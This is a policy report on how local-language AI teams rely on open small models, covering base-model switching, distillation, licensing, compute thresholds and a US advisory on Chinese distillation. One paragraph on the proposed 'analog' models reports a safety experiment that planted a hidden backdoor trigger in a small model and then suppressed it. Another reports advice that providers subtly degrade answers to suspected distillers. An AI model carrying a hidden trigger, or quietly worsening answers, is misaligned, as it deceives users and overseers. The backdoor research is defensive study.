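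AI Singapore chose Google's Gemma 2 partly for its tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that a model processes. A tokenizer designed mainly for English can break a Thai or Tamil word into many fragments, which makes training and use less efficient. William Tjhi of AI Singapore says in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that Gemma's tokenizer handled the region's languages better than other models' tokenizers did.

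For version 4, the team wanted a base that could also process images and long documents. It chose the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as large enough to be capable but still manageable to train. According to Google DeepMind, the engineers checked that the tokenizer needed no changes, then tested ideas on Gemma models with 1 and 4 billion parameters before training the 27-billion-parameter model. They found that Gemma had probably already been trained on the best public text in languages such as Indonesian, so new material helped more than repeating that text. Switching to a new base therefore takes more than rerunning the old training program, because the best mix of data depends on what the base has already been trained on.

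The standard formula gives a rough cost for the main stage of that work:

6 × 27 billion parameters × 500 billion tokens ≈ 8.1 × 10²² FLOP

If each GPU managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the job would take about 56,000 GPU-hours and cost about $170,000 to $675,000, at $3 to $12 per GPU-hour. Singapore's national programme has S$70 million for SEA-LION and another family of models, according to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. Ugandan teams have no comparable funding, but they can adapt a base model for far less, as they did with Sunflower in 88 GPU-hours.

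Suppliers may also cover part of the cost of adapting their models. For the Qwen version, Alibaba Cloud says the base model received further training on more than 100 billion Southeast Asian tokens, while AI Singapore lists only supervised fine-tuning, a form of instruction tuning. Both descriptions would be correct if Alibaba did the further pretraining and AI Singapore did the fine-tuning. That would fit TechNode's account, in which AI Singapore provided regional data and handled evaluation.

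The Gemma 3 version came out three months before the November release that TechNode presents as a switch from Meta to Alibaba, and AI Singapore has kept using Gemma since. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* quotes Mark Pereira, the programme's head of partnerships, on its "multi-architectural strategy". *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, in the catalogue LLM Reference, also lists a fifth version from November 2026 based on Qwen, Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, although some of the catalogue's other entries are out of date.

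SEA-LION uses several small base models but still relies on large open models. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team trained that model by distillation from the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and by merging models. A limit that kept the larger model closed could have affected SEA-LION even if Alibaba had still published the smaller Qwen model.

### If every supplier faced the same rule

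Sunbird and AI Singapore changed base models because another company offered something they wanted, not because their suppliers had stopped releasing models. Their experience is good evidence that switching is feasible and affordable when a comparable model is available, but it doesn't show what would happen if there were none.

If only one country limited releases, teams would still have alternatives. They could use Qwen if American companies stopped publishing small models, or Gemma if Chinese companies did. The French company Mistral is a more modest option. Consensusdrift found no new government project based on Mistral's models after Poland's in February 2025, but Morocco has since agreed to work with the company on models for Arabic, Darija and Amazigh.

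Developers would be less certain to keep releasing small models if the United States, China and Europe adopted matching limits. All the companies could in principle still publish small models, and each would decide separately, but their decisions would affect one another. If Alibaba stopped, Google would have a reason to continue, because it could win over many of the developers who use Alibaba's models. But Google would also face less competition, so it might release weaker models or release them less often.

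Developers seem unlikely to stop releasing small models entirely as long as some companies profit from selling cloud services and chips. More plausibly, they would release new models less often and in fewer sizes. Existing weights would remain available in either case, so the damage would build up gradually as local teams kept adapting increasingly outdated base models.

### Requiring companies to publish a small model

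Governments could try to remove the uncertainty by requiring developers to release small models. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it. The company would train the analog on the same data as the frontier model, with the same or a similar architecture, and then use distillation to make it behave more like the frontier model.

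The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the flagship's parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is roughly 2 to 20 billion, which covers the sizes that local teams most often adapt. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, it is 14 to 140 billion, so even the smallest permitted analog would be too big for most phones. The company would have to publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence one to three months after deploying the flagship, along with a description of the data and instructions for reproducing the training. Regulators could fine companies that did not comply, or suspend their future releases. Compliance would be voluntary for the first year.

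Upadhyay and colleagues want analogs mainly for safety research. They argue that researchers could develop a correction for a fault in the small model and then transfer that correction to the large one. In one experiment they cite, researchers built a hidden trigger for bad behaviour into a model with half a billion parameters, then found a way to suppress it. An adapted version of the correction cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5% in two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but a flagship can be hundreds of times larger, and Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only at that scale.

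They also consider companies' objections that an analog might reveal trade secrets, help people misuse AI or take customers from the paid flagship. They propose keeping the analog small, allowing time for a security check before release and limiting its capabilities so that it serves as a research tool rather than a commercial product. Those precautions could make it much less useful to Sunbird, which needs the best small model it can get. A company could comply by releasing a mediocre analog that performed poorly in every African language, and it would need to publish only one size.

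The estimated cost looks far too low for a competitive model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for 5,700 GPU-hours of initial training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 5,700 GPU-hours gives about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Alibaba used roughly 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B, about 220 times as much. That would take 1.25 million GPU-hours and cost about $15 million at the estimate's price of $12.29 per GPU-hour. Distillation might reduce the cost, but the requirement to train on the flagship's data would tend to increase it, because that data can run to tens of trillions of tokens.

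A company that can train a flagship model can afford even $15 million, so cost alone is not a good reason to reject the idea. The more serious problem for developing countries is that the proposal was not designed for them. A version designed for them might set a minimum quality standard, require several sizes, including one for phones, and make companies report how well each model works in different languages.

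### Publicly funded base models

Governments could also train base models themselves. In September 2025, Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre released Apertus under the Apache 2.0 licence, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages. The standard formula gives training compute of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the larger, nearly the same as Meta used for Llama 3.1 at those sizes. Both models would fall below a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

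In its developers' own tests, Apertus performed about as well as Llama 3.1, which was then more than a year old but still good enough to make a useful base. According to Featherless' *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026), AI Singapore adapted the smaller version of Apertus in February 2026 with 6.4 million instruction examples, which shows that a regional team can work with a public model. But AI Singapore returned to Qwen and Gemma for its next release in May, which suggests that it did not regard Apertus as a full replacement.

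Other governments are making similar investments. Consensusdrift cites Spain's ALIA and the European Union's OpenEuroLLM, and says Japan, India, Germany and South Korea are trying to train frontier models from scratch. About 86% of the language-model projects in the CNAS index have published their weights or say they will. But if the most ambitious projects succeed, a frontier limit might apply to their models too.

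Smaller projects are cheaper, but their results vary a lot. InkubaLM, a South African model with 0.4 billion parameters, scored 25.4% in Swahili on a four-choice general knowledge test used by Akera and colleagues, about the same as guessing. The larger Sunflower model scored 49.4%. The South African start-up Vambo AI trained a newer model, MORENA, from scratch with 1.5 billion parameters for 12 African languages (Whitehead, 2026, *Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch*). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* that MORENA beat models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on one language benchmark, including some that are eight times its size. Its languages include Swahili but not Luganda or Acholi, and a good score on a language benchmark does not make it as good a general-purpose base as Qwen.

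A group of governments could afford to train a model closer to Qwen. At $3 per GPU-hour, the 1.25 million GPU-hours needed to match Qwen3-8B's training compute would cost under $4 million. Staff, data and failed experiments could easily cost more, and compute alone would not reproduce Alibaba's training methods. The governments would also have to train a new model every year or so to keep up. Public funding could probably guarantee a steady supply of decent small models, but they would most likely trail the best commercial ones.

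## How distillation ties small models to restricted ones

Google and Alibaba train many of their small models using larger ones, so a limit on releasing frontier weights could lower the quality of small models without stopping anyone from publishing them. The risk depends on who owns the larger model. A company barred from publishing its flagship can still use it privately to train a small model for release. A university team in Kampala or Jakarta has to use somebody else's model, and needs access to it and permission to train on its output.

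### Training on a teacher's probabilities

A language model predicts the next token by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary training uses only the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In classic distillation, which *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) traces to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, the student model also learns from the probabilities, called soft targets, that a stronger teacher model gave to all the other tokens.

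Training tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The usual loss for distillation has two terms, and *Unlearning to Protect* (2026) uses the same combination to shrink a security system for connected devices:

loss = (1 − λ) × [−ln s(actual token)] + λ × Σ t(x) × ln[t(x) / s(x)]

Here s(x) and t(x) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the student gave the actual token a low probability. The second, the KL divergence, is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much weight the teacher's probabilities get.

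Suppose the training text reads "She poured the tea into the cup", and two students are predicting the last word. To keep the sums short, the vocabulary has only four words:

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| mug | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| glass | 9% | 15% | 5% |
| river | 1% | 5% | 40% |

Both students gave "cup" a probability of 50%, so both have a cross-entropy of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Ordinary training would treat them as equally good, although student B gives a high probability to tea being poured into a river. The KL divergence is about 0.05 for student A and 0.66 for student B. With λ at 0.5, their total losses are 0.37 and 0.68. A student can learn more from each token because the teacher's probabilities include information about three words that never appeared in the text.

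Developers sometimes soften the teacher's probabilities first, using a setting called temperature, so that unlikely words have more influence. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's figures become about 45%, 32%, 17% and 6%.

*Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes distilling a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the teacher, into a 4-billion-parameter student. The student first trains on 20,000 solutions written by the teacher. It then attempts each of 50,000 new prompts four times, and training adjusts it token by token towards the teacher's probabilities. This second stage, called on-policy distillation, gives the student practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which it would rarely see in the teacher's solutions.

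### Training on text and cutting down large models

A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can collect its written answers and fine-tune the student on them. The student gets less information this way, because the answers include only the word chosen at each position, not the probabilities of the alternatives. But the method works with any teacher that answers questions, including a closed one, and the two models don't need to split text into the same tokens.

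The third method, pruning, starts from the large model. The developer removes the layers or parts of layers that contribute least, then retrains what is left to repair the damage, usually with the original model as teacher. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models in Llama 3.2 partly by pruning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In 2024, Nvidia cut a 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and reported that each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch.

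| Method | What the developer needs from the large model | Possible through an ordinary API? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on probabilities | Its weights, or an API that returns full probabilities | Rarely |
| Training on teacher-written text | Its answers | Yes, if the terms allow it |
| Pruning and retraining | Its weights | No |

Closing a flagship model's weights would therefore leave outsiders with only one of the three methods, subject to the owner's terms, while the owner could still use all three.

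### When the developer owns the teacher

Google's Gemma models are the clearest case. For Gemma 2, Google trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens. The version distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, which was itself far from the frontier, averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, a large gain over the 60.3 for the version trained without a teacher.

The comparison favours distillation because it leaves out the teacher's compute. Running a 7-billion-parameter teacher over 500 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly more than the 6 × 10²¹ needed to train the student. With both included, the distilled model used more than twice the compute of the other model. A company training a family of models can save the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for several students, which reduces the teacher compute per student.

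Google trained every size of Gemma 3 by distillation, including the 27-billion-parameter model. That was the largest one Google released, so its teacher was presumably a model the public has never been able to download.

Alibaba does something similar after the main training run. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba distilled six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, from either Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship. The smaller models first trained on the larger models' answers and then went through on-policy distillation. In Alibaba's own comparison on Qwen3-8B, on-policy distillation raised the score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 55.0% to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from whether its answers are right, reached 67.6% from the same starting point and took almost ten times as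 many GPU-hours.

Those figures are little evidence of how well the model handles Luganda or Acholi, because much of the gain is in reasoning and mathematics problems have answers that a program can check. Teams that adapt the raw version of Qwen3-8B, which has had none of this later training, also don't get the benefit. But anyone who downloads the finished model gets skills that came partly from a model many times its size.

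Alibaba published both of its Qwen 3 teacher models, but distillation doesn't require the teacher to be published. Alibaba reused the same distillation process for its image-reading models, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). It also used its largest model to filter training questions before that model was ready to publish. An unfinished version tried each image-based question 16 times, and Alibaba threw out any question the model never got right.

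If a company were banned from publishing its flagship model's weights, it could still distill small models from the flagship and release them if it wanted to. A ban on training flagships would limit distillation itself. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, developers could not train new teacher models above 10²⁴ FLOP, so future small models would have to be distilled from existing models or from weaker new ones.

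### Writing training data in local languages

Outsiders mostly use strong models to make up for missing text. Many languages have few written examples of questions paired with good answers, and paying people to write thousands of them is slow and expensive. A strong model can write them in an afternoon, but if it is weak in the language, its examples will be poor training data. The 2025 version of ChatGPT, which mistook an Acholi question about passports for one about kilometres, would not have been a good source of Acholi examples.

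*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) deals with this problem by starting from dictionaries. The team compiled 194,000 entries pairing words in 10 African languages with English, then had leading language models expand entries into phrases, sentences and lessons. This produced 78,900 training examples, consisting of conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. The team trained tutoring models on these examples and released the models openly. Dictionary entries give the teacher models reliable material to work from, but the sentences built around them may still be unnatural.

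Developers can also use synthetic text in continued pretraining. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) adapted several open models to 20 African languages on 26 billion tokens, and got the best results by mixing ordinary text in those languages with code, mathematics and synthetic data. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen version averaged 63.58 on the team's tests, ahead of 60.71 for Gemma 3 27B, which is nearly twice the size. The main result does not separate the effect of synthetic data from that of the rest of the mixture. But the team concluded that a shortage of good instruction data was still limiting African models, and this is the kind of data other teams most often generate with a teacher model.

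### Open and closed teachers compared

The best evidence suggests that open models do well as teachers. If they taught much worse than closed ones, local teams would already depend on companies like OpenAI, and withholding the weights of more flagship models would change little. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) tested ten models as teachers in six languages. Each teacher produced 10,500 prompts and answers per language, in three separate runs, and the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on each set.

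Their score combines the quality of the teacher's text (how varied and fluent it is, and how another model rates it) with the student's results in cultural knowledge, mathematics and chat. A score of zero is average for the teachers tested.

| Teacher | Weights | Average of six languages | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Open | 0.71 | −0.06 | 1.15 |
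| Command A | Open | 0.55 | −1.36 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Open | 0.47 | −0.49 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 0.46 | −1.12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 0.14 | −0.96 | 0.18 |

Two mid-sized open models ranked highest on average, and even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma roughly matched GPT-4o mini. Size was a poor guide, since Llama 3.1 70B did worse than Gemma models a fraction of its size. In other research that *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* reviews, a teacher's fit to the task likewise mattered more than its benchmark scores, and a student could even do worse when the gap between the two models was too wide.

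The ranking of teachers isn't settled, though. Miranda and colleagues tested twelve teachers with Gemma 3 4B as the student in Arabic, German and Indonesian, and GPT-4o mini was the best. The method of generating the data mattered about as much as the choice of teacher. In Arabic, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.80 when it answered existing prompts but 0.03 when it generated both prompt and answer. In Indonesian, generating both worked far better.

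GPT-4o mini was also the only closed teacher, and it was a cheap model when OpenAI released it in 2024, so the test can't show that today's open models teach as well as the strongest closed ones. None of the six main languages has as little text as Acholi. Perhaps only the largest models have learned much of languages like that, so using a flagship model as the teacher could matter a good deal more for them. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on such languages.

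For languages with more text, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would leave good teachers available. Gemma 3 27B took about a quarter of that to train, and people have already downloaded it. But local teams would lose access to future open flagships, which they could otherwise study, run privately and distil using the full output probabilities. Some regional teams want teachers of that size. AI Singapore, for example, used the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as a teacher for one of its SEA-LION models.

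### Permission to use the answers

A team that replaces an open teacher with a closed one must accept the owner's terms. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without permission, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It is unclear whether a Luganda model for clinics competes with ChatGPT. A small team could ask for permission, but it would depend on the company's goodwill to get what many open licences grant everyone.

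Some open-weight licences restrict how developers can use a model or its output. Cohere's licence for Aya Expanse rules out commercial use, and Google's terms for Gemma 3 extend to models that others train on its output. The Apache 2.0 licence on Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 has neither restriction.

*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, considers breach of contract the strongest legal argument against distillation in most cases, ahead of copyright or trade secrets. It adds that contract terms do not bind people who never agreed to them. OpenAI would therefore have a weaker claim against a Kenyan start-up that downloaded a set of GPT answers than against the group that generated and published them.

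### How the law can count a teacher's compute

A compute threshold that ignores teacher models leaves a gap. A company could train a flagship model with 10²⁶ FLOP, keep it private, and distill it into a student model that takes far less compute to train but has some of the same dangerous abilities. Lawmakers can close the gap by counting the teacher's compute as part of the student's, but the threshold could then also cover harmless small models.

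The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require developers to count some, but not all, of the compute used in distillation. For the 10²³ threshold that marks a general-purpose model, developers count only the compute that directly changes the model's own weights. For the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, they must also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including data they discard, unless the data is publicly accessible. They can leave out the compute used to train the teacher model.

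Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 7% of the systemic-risk threshold. Its private flagship, with 400 billion active parameters, wrote 1.5 trillion of those tokens. The company kept only one draft in ten, so the flagship wrote 15 trillion tokens in total. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter:

2 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

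| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 7.2 × 10²³ | No |
| The same, plus the flagship's private drafts (EU method) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| EU method, if the company publishes the synthetic data | 7.2 × 10²³ | No |
| Everything, including the flagship's own training on 15 trillion tokens | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The small model passes the threshold only because its total includes the teacher's compute. The example is a high estimate, since few developers would generate that much text with so large a model. A teacher with 22 billion active parameters, like the Qwen 3 flagship, would add only 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP and leave the student well under the threshold. But trillions of synthetic tokens are realistic, since Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate that many for Qwen 3.

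Distillation from probabilities could take just as much compute. If the 400-billion-parameter flagship processed all 15 trillion training tokens once to supply soft targets, that would also take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This compute probably counts under the Commission's general rule, which includes all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, though the Commission doesn't mention this case specifically.

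Pruning gets the harshest treatment under the European Commission's guidelines, which count the compute that went into existing weights when a developer builds a new model from them. This should apply to a pruned model, although the guidelines don't discuss pruning directly. An 8-billion-parameter model pruned from the same flagship would start with all 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the flagship's training compute, whereas a similar model that only learned from the flagship's answers would start from zero.

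The company could still publish its student model, and should usually find it easy to argue that a model this small poses no systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding on developers, and the Commission says its list of exclusions may change as the technology changes.

New York tried a more direct approach and then dropped it. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, treated certain distilled models as frontier models regardless of how many operations their own training took. The law described distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. According to JD Supra, the larger model had to be a frontier model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and the smaller one had to cost more than $5 million in compute.

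That $5 million floor would have fully protected local teams, but not necessarily the companies that supply their models. Matching the training compute of Qwen3-8B costs between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the price of GPU time. A company releasing a similar small model distilled from a frontier model might therefore have fallen under the law, unless it could show that the small model was far less capable. The original act also barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it could have blocked some releases.

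Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the clause and the ban on deployment, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses nearly the same definition as California's law. It no longer covers a model simply because it was distilled from a frontier model. A state regulator will have broad powers to make further rules.

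### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, in breach of the owners' terms. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy but accepts that the technique itself is legitimate.

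For local teams, Alibaba is the most important company on the list, since most new derivative models start from Qwen. The agencies say Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' skills, including coding and customer service. According to AsiaOne, Alibaba's own researchers described in an April 2025 paper how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined it and used it to train smaller Qwen models. Some of the multilingual skill in small open models may therefore have come from closed American ones.

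The advisory publishes little evidence for its larger claims, and some of its dates are wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. This is a careless mistake in such a serious accusation, though DeepSeek could still have distilled the other models on the list.

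China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day as groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many US companies distil Chinese models, and it now threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. In private talks with US officials in July, Chinese officials had been a little more flexible, saying they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but making no firm commitments.

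People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, data and design. Anthropic, which wants a crackdown, argues that distillation saves a lot of compute and can bring Chinese models within months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

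### What a crackdown would do to small models

American companies have already made distillation harder. Z.AI planned to release a flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of stronger safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed person who spoke to Reuters for The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It released an improved version of a 750-billion-parameter model instead, and a chip shortage could delay the flagship further. The evidence that safeguards contributed is one person's account of one delay.

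If the safeguards keep working, they will probably affect small models later and less than flagships. Alibaba can still distil its existing large models into new small ones, and the Gemma 2 experiment suggests that a teacher doesn't have to be near the frontier to be useful. But Alibaba might lose a source of new skills and of good text in languages that its own models handle badly. Google would be unaffected because it owns the models it distils from.

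Sanctions would be more disruptive than technical safeguards. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that some US officials suggested during the summer restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither banned these models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. But in November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly recommended penalizing what they call illicit extraction.

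A ban aimed at American users could also affect developers in Uganda. MacCarthy, who favours banning only models that fail safety tests, points out that US law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, where most people get open weights. If the government ordered Hugging Face to remove Qwen, a team in Kampala could keep its existing copy and perhaps download new models from Alibaba's own site, but it would lose the tools, compressed versions and advice that other users share. The ban would apply equally to a flagship and an 8-billion-parameter model unless its drafters distinguished between them. It could easily harm local developers more than a limit on publishing frontier weights would.

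Restrictions on the derivatives would be hard to enforce. The House Homeland Security Committee complains that people can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They would therefore fall hardest on teams that disclose which models they build on, as Sunbird does with Qwen.

Safeguards against distillation could also hinder people making local-language data. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to watch for unusually heavy use and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A team that asks Claude for 80,000 Hausa conversations in a week might look suspicious, even if its purpose is acceptable. Worsened answers would be hard to notice in a language with few tests and few professional translators, and the model trained on them would learn the errors. An approved programme for local-language projects, with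 clear permission to train on the output, would avoid most of this problem with little burden on the companies.

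## How thresholds could come to cover small models

Small models are well below the compute thresholds in most frontier laws. But they keep improving and lawmakers can change the thresholds, so a limit that excludes small models in 2026 may cover them in 2030.

Limits on frontier models could come to cover small models in several ways. Developers might train small models on enough data to cross a compute threshold, or small models might gain the capabilities that a danger test measures. Regulators might lower the threshold. Legislators might also define the covered models so loosely that ordinary models qualify. A loose definition could cover models with about 8 billion parameters immediately, while a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably not cover them for many years.

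### Training small models for longer

Developers have a good reason to keep training small models on more data. A small model costs less to run than a large one, so if millions of people use it, the savings soon cover the cost of the extra training. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion a year later. Alibaba then used about 36 trillion for Qwen3-8B.

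If training compute grows by the same factor each year, the time it takes to reach a fixed threshold is:

years = ln(threshold ÷ current compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Alibaba used 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Qwen3-8B, and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 5.6 times that amount. If training compute for models of this size doubles every year, they will reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2.5 years and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 5.8 years. The second threshold is ten times as high but takes only 3.3 years longer to reach, because a tenfold increase requires about 3.3 doublings.

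Small models' compute actually grew faster than that between 2023 and 2025:

| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Years to 10²⁵ | Years to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Assumption | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 3.4 times | Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) to Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 5.6 times | Llama 2 7B (July 2023) to Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | 1.0 | 2.3 |

These times are all counted from April 2025, and the growth rates rest on only three models from two companies. The fastest rate has probably not lasted. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by about April 2026, which requires some 208 trillion training tokens, nearly six times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen 3. No developer seems to have reported training such a small model on close to that many. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 2,080 trillion tokens. Good text is limited, and each extra trillion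 tokens improves a small model less than the one before, so growth is more likely to slow than to continue at these rates.

Mid-sized models are much closer to the threshold. A 32-billion-parameter model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP at about 52 trillion training tokens, less than 50% more than Alibaba used for Qwen3-32B, the base of the larger Sunflower model. The next generation could use that many, so the EU's threshold could soon cover Qwen3-32B's successor, though Alibaba could still publish it.

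Developers can keep training compute down by limiting the number of active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active. Training it on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third of what Qwen3-8B needed. In scores collected by Epoch AI, its July 2025 version still got 71% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 66.8% for Qwen3-32B, which took about eleven times as much training compute.

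The compute used to train the largest open models hardly grew between May 2025 and January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that flagship open models released in that period, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The top score among these models still rose from 142 to 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. If small models follow the same pattern, they could get much better without coming closer to a compute threshold.

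### When small models reach a fixed level of ability

A capability test reflects those improvements. It also reflects gains from better data, distillation and letting a model reason for longer before it answers, many of which a compute threshold misses. Small models should therefore tend to reach a fixed level of ability before they reach a high compute threshold.

The newest figures on how far open models trail closed ones cover models of every size. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the average gap since January 2026 was four months, or 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at three months and 7 points. The true gap is probably wider, because companies don't always release their most capable closed models and the ECI can include only models with public results.

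*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal project that used a different index, got a similar result. Its June snapshot shows the open model GLM-5.2 matching a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An open model can therefore be only a few months behind a particular closed model and still score well below the best one.

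Small models take longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate. Many of the models it covered had 14 to 33 billion parameters, so they were mid-sized and too big for most phones. But some much smaller models also did well:

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
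|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 | 26% | 48% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI, closed) | September 2024 | Not published | 60% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8 | 61% | 74% |
| Hunyuan-7B (Tencent) | August 2025 | 7.5 | 60% | 58% |
| Hunyuan-4B (Tencent) | August 2025 | 4 | 61% | 52% |

The third model is a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its own flagship model. It matched o1-mini on both tests about eight months after OpenAI released that model, and scored more than twice as high on GPQA as Llama 3.1 8B had ten months earlier. If a rule ignored the compute used for the flagship, the compute it counted would reflect almost none of this gain.

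Suppose a government sets a hacking test at a level that only the best closed model can reach today. If these average gaps held for hacking, an open flagship would reach that level in about four months, and a model that runs on a gaming card would reach it in six months to a year. Under the yearly doubling assumption, an 8-billion-parameter model would not reach 10²⁶ FLOP until early 2031. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2027, so the capability test would cover small models before that threshold by a much shorter time, and might not cover them first.

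That timetable holds only if broad benchmarks predict the dangerous skill, and the table gives reason to doubt that they do. Hunyuan-4B equalled o1-mini on GPQA but was 22 points behind on MMLU-Pro, a wider test of academic subjects. A government that saw only the GPQA score would have greatly overestimated the model. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, which would make the real gap somewhat longer than measured. Lambert (2026) similarly objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that reducing the gap to one number hides which abilities the models have.

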